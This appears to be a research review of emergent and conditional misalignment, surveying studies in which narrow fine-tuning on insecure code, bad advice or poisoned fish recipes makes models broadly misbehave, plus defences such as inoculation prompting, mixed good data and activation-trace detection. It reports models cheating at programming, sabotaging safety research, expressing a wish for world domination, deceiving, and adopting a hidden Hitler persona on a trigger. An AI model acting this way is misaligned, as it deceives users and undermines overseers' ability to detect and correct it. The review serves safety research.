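Anthropic does not yet know what causes this variation, or how much of it is undesirable. One possible cause is that training for consistent values works better in languages with more training data. The variation could arise even if Claude uses the same features in every language, because a shared feature can be more active in some languages than in others, but Anthropic did not examine the model's internal activity. Speakers of different languages have different conversational norms, so using exactly the same tone everywhere might serve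 some of them badly. Differences in warmth would be a clearer problem if they came with differences in accuracy, as they did when Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warmer, but Anthropic's study did not measure accuracy.

Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written at Anthropic in December 2026. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions recent misbehaviour by Claude and other AI systems, including cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

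Lindsey's statement is a general judgement rather than an experimental result, but Lindsey sees many training efforts that outsiders do not. The statement describes how alignment training often turns out, so it is compatible with the successes that Kutasov and colleagues reported seven months earlier. They tried many versions of their datasets and highlighted the ones that generalized surprisingly well, so their results show what such training can achieve.

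### Better behaviour and shared features

None of these experiments shows that alignment training worked through a shared feature. The most suggestive result is that training only on health conversations reduced cheating in programming. A shared feature for honesty would explain this well, but the training may instead have taught the model to work more carefully in general. Better programming skill may also reduce the need to cheat, and the model trained on all 12 domains solved 30.5% of the problems on one ordinary programming benchmark, compared with the baseline's 23.4%. But skill alone would not explain the reduction in cheating, because the problems in the cheating test were impossible.

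The model could also have learned to recognize tests and behave better in them. Jagadeesh and colleagues checked this with 16 evaluations drawn from real use of OpenAI's models. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, so its improvement was not limited to artificial tests. The average gain was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53 evaluations. Part of that difference could come from the model recognizing artificial tests, but the evaluations also measured different things.

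Before training anything, Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the scores of many OpenAI models to look for a common factor behind good behaviour. If one underlying tendency controlled behaviour across the evaluations, a model that did well on one should have done well on the others. The average rank correlation between evaluations was only 0.11, though this was higher than expected by chance. A single factor accounted for 28% of the variation, compared with 15–21% expected by chance. Even this weak pattern might not come from shared features, because newer models have generally had better training of every kind and could improve on many evaluations for separate reasons.

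To distinguish these explanations, researchers could find a direction for honesty in the health-only model's health conversations and suppress it during programming tasks. If cheating returned to the baseline's level and programming ability stayed the same, a shared feature would be the best explanation.

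## How training on narrow bad examples spreads misbehaviour

Training on health conversations alone made one of OpenAI's models cheat less at programming. Narrow training can also spread misbehaviour to unrelated tasks, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response in which the assistant gave code with a security flaw and did not mention it. When asked about things unrelated to code, the resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes (recounted in Nadaf, 2026, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*).

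A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment, and also for coherence so that gibberish would not count as misbehaviour. On eight questions, 20% of the answers were misaligned, but on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that Betley and colleagues picked the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore a better guide to how far the misbehaviour spread.

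In one control, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, so training on code alone was not enough to cause the misbehaviour. In another, the examples presented almost the same flawed code as material for a security course, and the misbehaviour largely disappeared. So the misbehaviour presumably depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions.

### Bad advice and cheating

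In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight domains, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. Wrong answers in every domain produced broad misalignment, and more than insecure code did, while correct answers produced none. After training on bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than absurd ones.

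The same thing happened when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward carries much less information than a written example, so they take this as a sign that the training drew on something the model already represented.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied a more realistic cause, reward hacking in Anthropic's production training. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a Claude model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. That desire disappeared when the training prompts explicitly asked the model to cheat.

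Wang and colleagues found milder effects from reward hacking on real programming tasks. Their model became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but it scored 0% on their main test of misalignment. That test counted malicious, illegal or unethical answers but not answers that only expressed a wish for more power, so the two companies' results may differ less than they seem to.

### Characters learned in pretraining

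The most popular explanation starts with pretraining, when a network has to represent many kinds of character to predict stories, speeches and forum arguments. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. Each training example then acts as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Someone who hides flaws in code is more likely than most people to be malicious, so training on examples of this makes the Assistant more malicious in general.

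Some invented numbers show how such evidence could add up. Suppose a model gives a weight of 99% to a conscientious Assistant, which hides a flaw in 1% of programs, and 1% to a malicious one, which does so in 50%. After one flawed program, the weight on the malicious character is 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0099), or about 34%. After two, it is 96%. But if the user has asked for flawed code, both characters would supply it equally often, so the weights would not change. This would explain both the security-course control and Anthropic's remedy for cheating. However, training does not literally do this calculation, so the explanation needs evidence from inside the models.

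Wang and colleagues looked for that evidence with a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into separate features, much like the transcoders used to study languages. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on wrong answers. They strengthened each one in the original model and kept the ten that most affected misbehaviour. The feature with the largest effect, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

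The other nine features had somewhat different effects. Several concerned sarcasm, and strengthening one for satire produced factual errors, while strengthening the toxic persona feature did not. Different datasets also activated different mixtures of features. It is therefore a simplification to say that these models learned "a bad character".

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

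Anthropic's work on persona vectors (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) started from descriptions of traits, such as "evil", rather than from a fine-tuned model. A description is enough to extract a trait's vector automatically, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Marks and colleagues report that both prompts and training data can shift a model along these vectors, which they take as a sign that fine-tuning selects characters much as a prompt does.

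### Why the general solution is easier to learn

Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that learning to give bad advice only about medicine is harder for a model than learning general misalignment. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the general solution did much better when Soligo's team compared the two on efficiency and stability.

A small example shows where the efficiency could come from. Suppose a character feature has an activity of 3 in every conversation, and a medical feature has an activity of 1 in medical conversations and 0 elsewhere. Training has to raise the harmfulness score of medical conversations, (3, 1), by 1. The smallest weight change that does this is (0.3, 0.1), which has length 0.32 and also raises the score of all other conversations, (3, 0), by 0.9. Changing only the medical weight, by (0, 1), takes a change of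 length 1, about three times as large. Training on medical examples alone moves the weights along (3, 1), as in the overlap formula, and nothing in the data penalizes the spread to other conversations.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules to try to reach a less general solution. On tests with at least 200 questions, when one run learned the bad advice better than another, its alignment score was never more than about five points higher on a 100-point scale.

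The order in which models learn fits this account less well. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training on insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment became statistically detectable, so stopping early avoided most of the harm. The models may learn a narrow solution first, or the general change may start early but be too weak to show in their answers.

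Nadaf found some evidence that misbehaviour begins to spread early in training. The first training step on insecure code made misaligned answers to unrelated questions more probable, slightly more so than a step on the same code framed as educational. But relative to the size of the step, harmless chat data had an even larger effect, so this measure reflects much besides misalignment.

### Tests of a shared cause

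Nadaf also ran the most direct test of whether the misbehaviour works through existing character features. Before any fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B processed the same responses twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the responses were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker's supposed character. The directions computed from these differences overlapped strongly across four domains, including code.

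Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad examples while removing all activity along these directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%, but removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adding the directions to the original model made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

This is good evidence that the directions can cause broad misbehaviour, but the removal also stopped the model from giving bad advice in the training domain. It may have prevented the model from learning the bad behaviour at all, instead of keeping that behaviour narrow. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misbehaviour. The model had also been through ordinary post-training, so the experiment can't show that the directions came from pretraining.

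Separately trained models might also share the components that use such directions. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on different kinds of bad advice and ranked 368 heads by how far each moved the activations in a misaligned direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three models. If each top five were random, the expected number of shared heads would be less than 0.001.

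The researchers then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
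| Extreme-sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three common heads were also partly interchangeable across models. Output from one model's heads restored 59% to 119% of their effect on another model's preference for misaligned answers. These rates come from only nine questions, though, and substantial misbehaviour remained, especially in the medical model.

### Where the sharing stops

All three of those datasets consisted of advice. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found much less overlap between the misalignment directions produced by advice and by code. In a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the directions for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for medical advice and insecure code.

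Li and colleagues also tested how suppressing misalignment directions affects behaviour, which matters because low cosine similarity can be misleading, as research on truth directions has shown. Suppressing the medical model's misalignment direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Suppressing the insecure-code model's direction in the medical model raised them to 15.3%. These results are strong evidence that no single direction causes every case of emergent misalignment.

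Li and colleagues' result partly conflicts with Nadaf's finding that code shares its character directions with other domains, possibly because Nadaf found those directions before fine-tuning, whereas Li and colleagues measured them afterwards. A model may have a shared character feature that training on code strengthens only slightly, much as Park's city-map networks sometimes learned new facts without using their shared map.

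Format affects the amount of misbehaviour as well as its direction. Li and colleagues wrote the same content as advice and as code, in which, for example, the assistant completed a function that returned a bad answer. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, separated topic from task more systematically. They created bad training data for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization). Misbehaviour usually spread easily to a new topic but less well to a new task, although it spread strongly between advice and tutoring. Similarly, refusal spread from politics to unrelated harmful topics but often fails when the format changes.

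Training on good examples can reverse the effect, and the choice of task seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. Askin and colleagues also found that aligned data from most topics and tasks brought misalignment close to zero. But in *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) report that apparently rapid recovery largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. They reproduced emergent misalignment, but found it very sensitive to superficial properties of the data.

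### Which questions bring out misbehaviour

Misalignment rates vary widely between questions, which an average doesn't show. In Nadaf's main test, the fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers to 25 of 83 groups of questions, but nearly half of its answers to some other groups were misaligned. Part of the difference comes from how much room a question leaves for a harmful answer. Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on questions that left more room, as a request for marriage advice does compared with a request to summarize a passage of mathematics.

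The original model's activations also help predict where misbehaviour will appear. Li and colleagues took 822 user prompts and measured how far the original model's activations on each one were from its average activations on the prompts in the bad training data. They then fine-tuned the model on that data and scored the harmfulness of its answers to the 822 prompts. Prompts closer to the training average tended to produce more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

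This result makes the spread look much less mysterious, because the overlap formula predicts it. However, the correlation overstates how well the method works, because Li and colleagues calculated it from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer that worked best. For the three advice datasets, but not for insecure code, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which left more room for harm.

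Zhang and colleagues used activations from before fine-tuning to predict scores on individual questions, and explained 20–50% of the variation in those scores. Activations from both the pretrained model and the later chat model worked, so some of the pattern in the scores was probably present before post-training. The fine-tuning data must account for some of the rest, since different datasets made the same model misbehave on different questions.

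Li and colleagues argue that their results refute the idea of an evil persona. When they told models to be evil in a prompt, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was only −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. But the correlations for prompting ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and the Olmo figure is about the same as after fine-tuning. The results are evidence against a switch to one evil character in every situation, but they are compatible with a weaker version of the persona account, in which training strengthens a character feature that affects some prompts more than others.

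Misalignment rates from different experiments are not directly comparable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate for the same answers changes substantially depending on which judge or threshold is used, and that the usual test can count a general loss of ability as misalignment.

### Whether breadth makes failures spread further

Breadth could matter in the bad data or in pretraining. Nadaf tested breadth in the bad data by spreading a fixed amount of it over four domains instead of one. The share of misaligned answers was 26.9%, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Bad data from two domains, code and finance, produced 41% misaligned answers. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities of prepared answers, showed a small extra effect from combining domains, but the effect reversed when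 Nadaf also counted changes in the probability of aligned answers. Equally varied harmless data produced only 1% misaligned answers, so variety alone did not cause the misalignment.

Broader pretraining might make failures spread further by giving a model more character features and more uses for each. No experiment appears to have tested this by varying the breadth of pretraining, and the available comparisons vary other things, such as model size.

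Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only the two largest chat models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both runs. Across these 12 models and GPT-4o, size correlated at 0.67 with the severity of the misalignment. Larger models usually learn from more text, but they also differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence about pretraining. Small models can also become misaligned. After training on bad advice, Haseeb and Tahir's 3-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers to 27–35% of the questions in their largest test.

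More alignment training before the bad data doesn't consistently change how much misbehaviour spreads. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), perhaps because they had more to lose. The chat version of DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.1 and 4.4 points on a ten-point scale in the two runs, whereas the base version lost 1.3 and 2.3. But Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became about equally misaligned with and without safety training, and that under reinforcement learning, o3-mini became more misaligned without safety training than with it. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model also resisted the spread of misbehaviour from bad medical advice. The kind of alignment training may matter more than the amount.

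*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares four models whose pretraining data about AI differed. One was trained on extra text about well-behaved AI, and another on filtered data. These two misbehaved less at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three narrow datasets. Changing what pretraining teaches about AI gave little protection, though the models could still have learned about villains and other bad characters from text unrelated to AI.

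Askin and colleagues built a small network from scratch so that they could control all of its pretraining. Each of its artificial tasks had two valid answers. They trained the network to give the first, then fine-tuned it to give the second in a single domain. They also varied the share of second answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. This made little difference on the easiest task, where the change in other domains stayed at 15–18%. On the hardest task, the change in other domains rose from about 7% to 15%. They varied how much of the unwanted behaviour the network had seen, but kept the range of domains and tasks the same.

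In a related experiment with six tasks, the unwanted answer spread further between domains when the network had learned the task well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a well-learned task relies on computations that several domains share, though they did not examine the network's internal computations to check this. If they are right, broad pretraining that makes a model better at a task would also make unwanted behaviour trained on that task spread further.

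## What happens when bad examples are mixed into broad training

In most experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers train a model only on bad examples, which developers would rarely do. Real post-training data come from many sources, and the faulty part is usually small, such as a batch of wrong medical answers or a programming exercise that rewards cheating. Broad training could help here, because thousands of good examples might correct any shared feature the bad ones strengthened. But a model can also fit both kinds of example by behaving badly only in contexts like those in the bad examples.

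### How good data can leave a fault in place

A small example shows how both things can happen at once. Suppose three features determine how harmful a model's answer is. The first is active in every conversation, the second when the user mentions computer security, and the third when the user asks for security advice. Training finds the smallest weights on these features that give bad examples a harmfulness score of 1 and good examples a score of 0.

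| Training examples | Weights | Ordinary question | Ordinary question after a mention of security | Request for security advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1 |
| Also good ordinary chat | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Also good answers after a mention of security | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Training on ordinary chat removes the weight on the feature that is active everywhere, so the model passes any test that doesn't involve security. The other two weights remain because their features don't appear in the chat data. A user who mentions a hacked laptop and then asks about something else still gets a fairly harmful answer. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) use the title phrase for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training examples.

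### Poisonous fish and insecure code

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes. Every fish or seafood recipe contained something poisonous, such as oleander leaves in baked cod, and all the other recipes were safe. They then asked the models the eight questions commonly used to test for emergent misalignment, along with a sea-themed version of each.

When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's, so a developer who ran only the ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. The fault was easier to detect in GPT-4.1, which gave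 misaligned answers to some ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

This dataset contains no safe fish recipes, which makes it unusually easy to separate behaviour by context. The separation was still imperfect when Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 7B. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, 17.8% of questions with a marine cue and 25.3% of questions with a sentence about cooking, although four fifths of the recipes in its training data were safe.

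In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with helpful chat conversations. They asked the eight questions with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, standard test | Misaligned, code-like prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
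| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When a tenth of the training data was ordinary chat, GPT-4o's rate of misbehaviour on the standard test fell from the original 20% to nearly zero, so the standard score is almost no guide to how much bad data the model has seen. With the code-like prompt, the models still gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to code, as if the prompt had switched on the same broad change that undiluted training produces. A shared feature that only certain contexts activate could explain this, but Dubiński and colleagues did not examine the models' internals to check.

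The open model DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with both insecure code and bad security advice. Mai and Kaczér found no such effect from diluted insecure code in Qwen2.5 7B, but undiluted insecure code had barely affected that model either.

### How small a share can do harm

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* that making 1% of a standard fine-tuning dataset bad can reduce honesty by more than 20%. They mixed bad medical advice into 10,000 ordinary instructions and used the MASK benchmark, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. The 20% figure is for Qwen2.5 7B. For Llama 3.1 8B, they give full results on three parts of the benchmark, where higher scores mean more honesty.

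| Llama 3.1 8B | Providing facts | Disinformation | Statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.8 | 48.0 | 70.8 |
| Ordinary instructions only | 62.8 | 42.4 | 29.2 |
| With 1% bad medical advice | 50.4 | 28.8 | 29.2 |
| With 10% | 39.4 | 39.2 | 17.7 |
| With 20% | 33.9 | 27.2 | 15.6 |

The right baseline for measuring the effect of bad advice is the model trained only on ordinary instructions, because that training alone raised the honesty score for providing facts by 15 points and lowered the one for statistics by more than 40. Compared with that baseline, the model trained with 1% bad advice scored about 12 points lower on facts and 14 lower on disinformation, but no lower on statistics. Its facts score was still slightly higher than the original model's.

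A separate test of deception gives less support. Llama's deception rate was 25.7% in the control, 21.1% with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Qwen's rose from 18.9% to 26.3% as the share of bad advice grew to 20%, but it did not rise steadily with a different set of ordinary instructions. The test has only 180 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

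A very small share of bad data can therefore probably reduce honesty on some tests, though 1% is not a dependable threshold. Hu and colleagues also did not vary how closely the test prompts resembled the medical data, so honesty could have fallen generally or mostly in certain contexts. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the bad examples can lower a model's misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which ones are removed.

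### Good training after bad

A developer who discovers a fault may try to fix it with more alignment training. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models first on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat conversations. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test. With the code-like prompt, it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as on the standard test. The original model never did.

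The fault survived at 0.41%, far below the 22.3% that remained when good and bad data were mixed at four to one. The lower figure came from training on good data after bad data, with fewer than two good conversations for each piece of insecure code. Good data may therefore work much better after bad data than alongside it, perhaps because the model no longer has to keep producing insecure code while it learns to behave well. Dubiński and colleagues did not set out to compare the two methods, so this conclusion is tentative.

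A more realistic case, from Anthropic's work on reward hacking, was less reassuring. MacDiarmid and colleagues took a model that had learned to cheat and gave it further safety training on chat-like prompts. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, misbehaviour fell to zero in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. The safety training was good, but its format was apparently too narrow.

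### Describing the bad behaviour as acceptable

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad examples in the data but adds an instruction that makes the behaviour seem expected, such as a statement that cheating is allowed. The behaviour is then weaker evidence about the Assistant's character. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90%, and Anthropic has used it in training Claude.

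The instruction can itself trigger misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the security-course version of the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4.1. The model gave almost no misaligned answers on the standard test, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the test questions were also presented as class materials. For GPT-4o, only 0.3% were misaligned with that framing.

The triggers can be hard to guess. One dataset mixed 90 answers that matched details of Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, with about 3,000 harmless examples. After ordinary training on it, GPT-4.1 called itself Hitler in 31% of its replies when asked its name in that format. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training brought this rate close to zero in most runs. But with the same instruction in testing, the rate was nearly 100%. It was also substantial with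 "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even with an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters. A different inoculation prompt produced a narrower trigger, which worked only in its original wording or a close paraphrase.

These experiments mostly used answers written by another model, whereas Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and includes its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences on a dataset of deliberately wrong trivia answers. With the inoculation prompt present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including reasoning in the training data reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. Much of that drop may have another cause, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers used the same reasoning model's answers without the reasoning.

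Dubiński and colleagues still think all these measures could be useful. Mixing in good data, training on it afterwards and inoculation often eliminate misbehaviour on ordinary prompts and usually reduce it on prompts that resemble the bad data. With the Hitler dataset, however, the inoculation prompt brought out the persona more often than ordinary training had.

### Good answers in the bad context

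The three-feature example suggests fixing this by showing the model good answers in the context where it has seen only bad ones. Mai and Kaczér tested this on Qwen2.5 7B by taking users' descriptions of their situations from the fine-tuning prompts and attaching them to ordinary questions that already had good answers. In one example, a user describes a possible security breach at work and then asks about people with blue eyes who want to be chefs.

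This table gives the share of misaligned answers after training on bad security advice. Each method that adds good data adds the same number of examples.

| Training data | Ordinary questions | Ordinary questions after a mention of security | Requests for security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad security advice | 36.0% | 63.4% | 91.3% |
| Also ordinary good examples | 1.9% | 18.9% | 93.8% |
| Also good examples, half with borrowed context | 1.2% | 2.6% | 92.9% |

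The results closely match the toy example. With bad legal or medical advice, ordinary good examples left even greater misalignment when the subject was mentioned (41.9% and 58.2%, respectively), and the borrowed context reduced it to 6.1% and 12.8%. The method also worked when bad advice made up only 10% of the original data. But the model still gives the bad advice almost every time a user asks for it.

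Some of the misbehaviour after a cue might just be the trained behaviour, since a user who mentions an illness before saying "I feel bored" could seem to want medical advice. Mai and Kaczér separated out the prompts that could not reasonably be read that way. With ordinary good examples in the training data, 17% to 52% of the answers to these prompts were still misaligned, depending on the subject, so the trained behaviour does not explain all of the misbehaviour.

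The borrowed sentences helped even when they came from outside the affected subject. Sentences from everyday chats produced about three quarters of the improvement, while repeating the good examples without added context produced none. This is a good argument for one kind of breadth, where the same good behaviour follows many different descriptions of a user's situation. More plain questions with good answers would not add this kind of breadth.

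### When no single example is bad

To avoid these problems by filtering the data, developers would have to recognize every bad example. Even acceptable examples can cause misalignment in a narrow area, as Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) show in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They fine-tuned four small open models on 1,000 examples in which keeping or sharing data was appropriate, such as preserving research data so that others could repeat a study. On questions about people's private data, misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Examples about choosing animals by sex for breeding had an even larger effect on answers to questions about equality between men and women.

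Scores on general misalignment tests barely changed. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably fix the privacy problem, but adding about 50 good privacy examples did. The directions associated with misbehaviour in different domains were also nearly perpendicular, which suggests that the models had not acquired a single bad character that general safety data could correct, although low cosine similarity can be misleading.

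The researchers built the test questions to resemble the training questions, and rewording the test questions reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. They also trained on one narrow dataset at a time, so the effect could be smaller in a broad mixture.

### Looking for traces inside the model

If the right prompt is hard to guess, a developer might look for the fault in the model's activations instead. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared models' activations on the first few tokens of unrelated web text before and after narrow fine-tuning. The average difference contained information about the fine-tuning data. When the researchers added this difference to the activations of a model trained on risky financial advice, a request for a joke about a barista produced text about high-growth stocks.

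An AI agent with access to these traces identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only question the models, with up to 50 prompts, identified it for 39%.

When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary chat data into bad advice on finance, medicine or sport, the traces left by training became fainter, but the agent could still use them. The models also still misbehaved, even on standard questions, and the topic of the advice affected this much more than the mixing did. Dubiński and colleagues found almost no misbehaviour on standard questions, and the reason for the difference is unclear. In models trained on documents containing false facts, adding twice as much ordinary web text brought one measure of the traces close to normal, while most of the models still learned the facts.

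Broad chat training left little or no trace of this kind. The method therefore works best on narrowly trained models, where the fault is already easier to find. A faint trace in a broadly trained model is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### Tests that vary the context

An average score can hide a local failure even when the test includes the context that triggers it. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 22% of the time in code-like contexts and never elsewhere. If 10 of a test's 1,000 prompts have such a context, the model should give about two bad answers, and the overall rate of 0.2% looks like noise. If the test instead puts 100 prompts in each of ten contexts, one of them code-like, the model should give about 22 bad answers in that context. The developer still has to report each context separately, because the overall rate would be only 2.2%.

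The test should ask the same question in each context, so that differences between questions do not obscure the effect. Mai and Kaczér paired every cue about the training subject with one about everyday life. Before asking how to make quick money, the user might mention changing administrator passwords or reorganizing recipe cards. If the model misbehaves only after the mention of passwords, the cause is the subject rather than the extra sentence. Running the same prompts on the original model, and on one trained on good data from the same subject, would rule out the prompts themselves as the cause of bad answers.

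In the mixtures of insecure code and chat, average misbehaviour across questions rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

Detecting rare failures takes many samples. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer in a given context, a developer needs about 12 answers if the rate of bad answers there is 22.3%, but about 730 if it is 0.41%. Few developers could collect that many answers for every possible context, so they have to choose which contexts to test. Their own training data are the best guide, because each source has its own subjects, formats and system prompts. Developers could also use the rule that Mai and Kaczér used to collect training sentences to collect test sentences, as long as they kept the two sets apart.

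The same approach could test how widely a protective method works. Jagadeesh and colleagues' trait-trained model learned bad medical advice without much damage to its general behaviour. Asking the model unrelated questions that mention an illness would show whether there was also hidden damage. Outside evaluators seldom have access to the training data, so they would have to guess which contexts to test, and the Hitler experiment shows how easily they could miss one.
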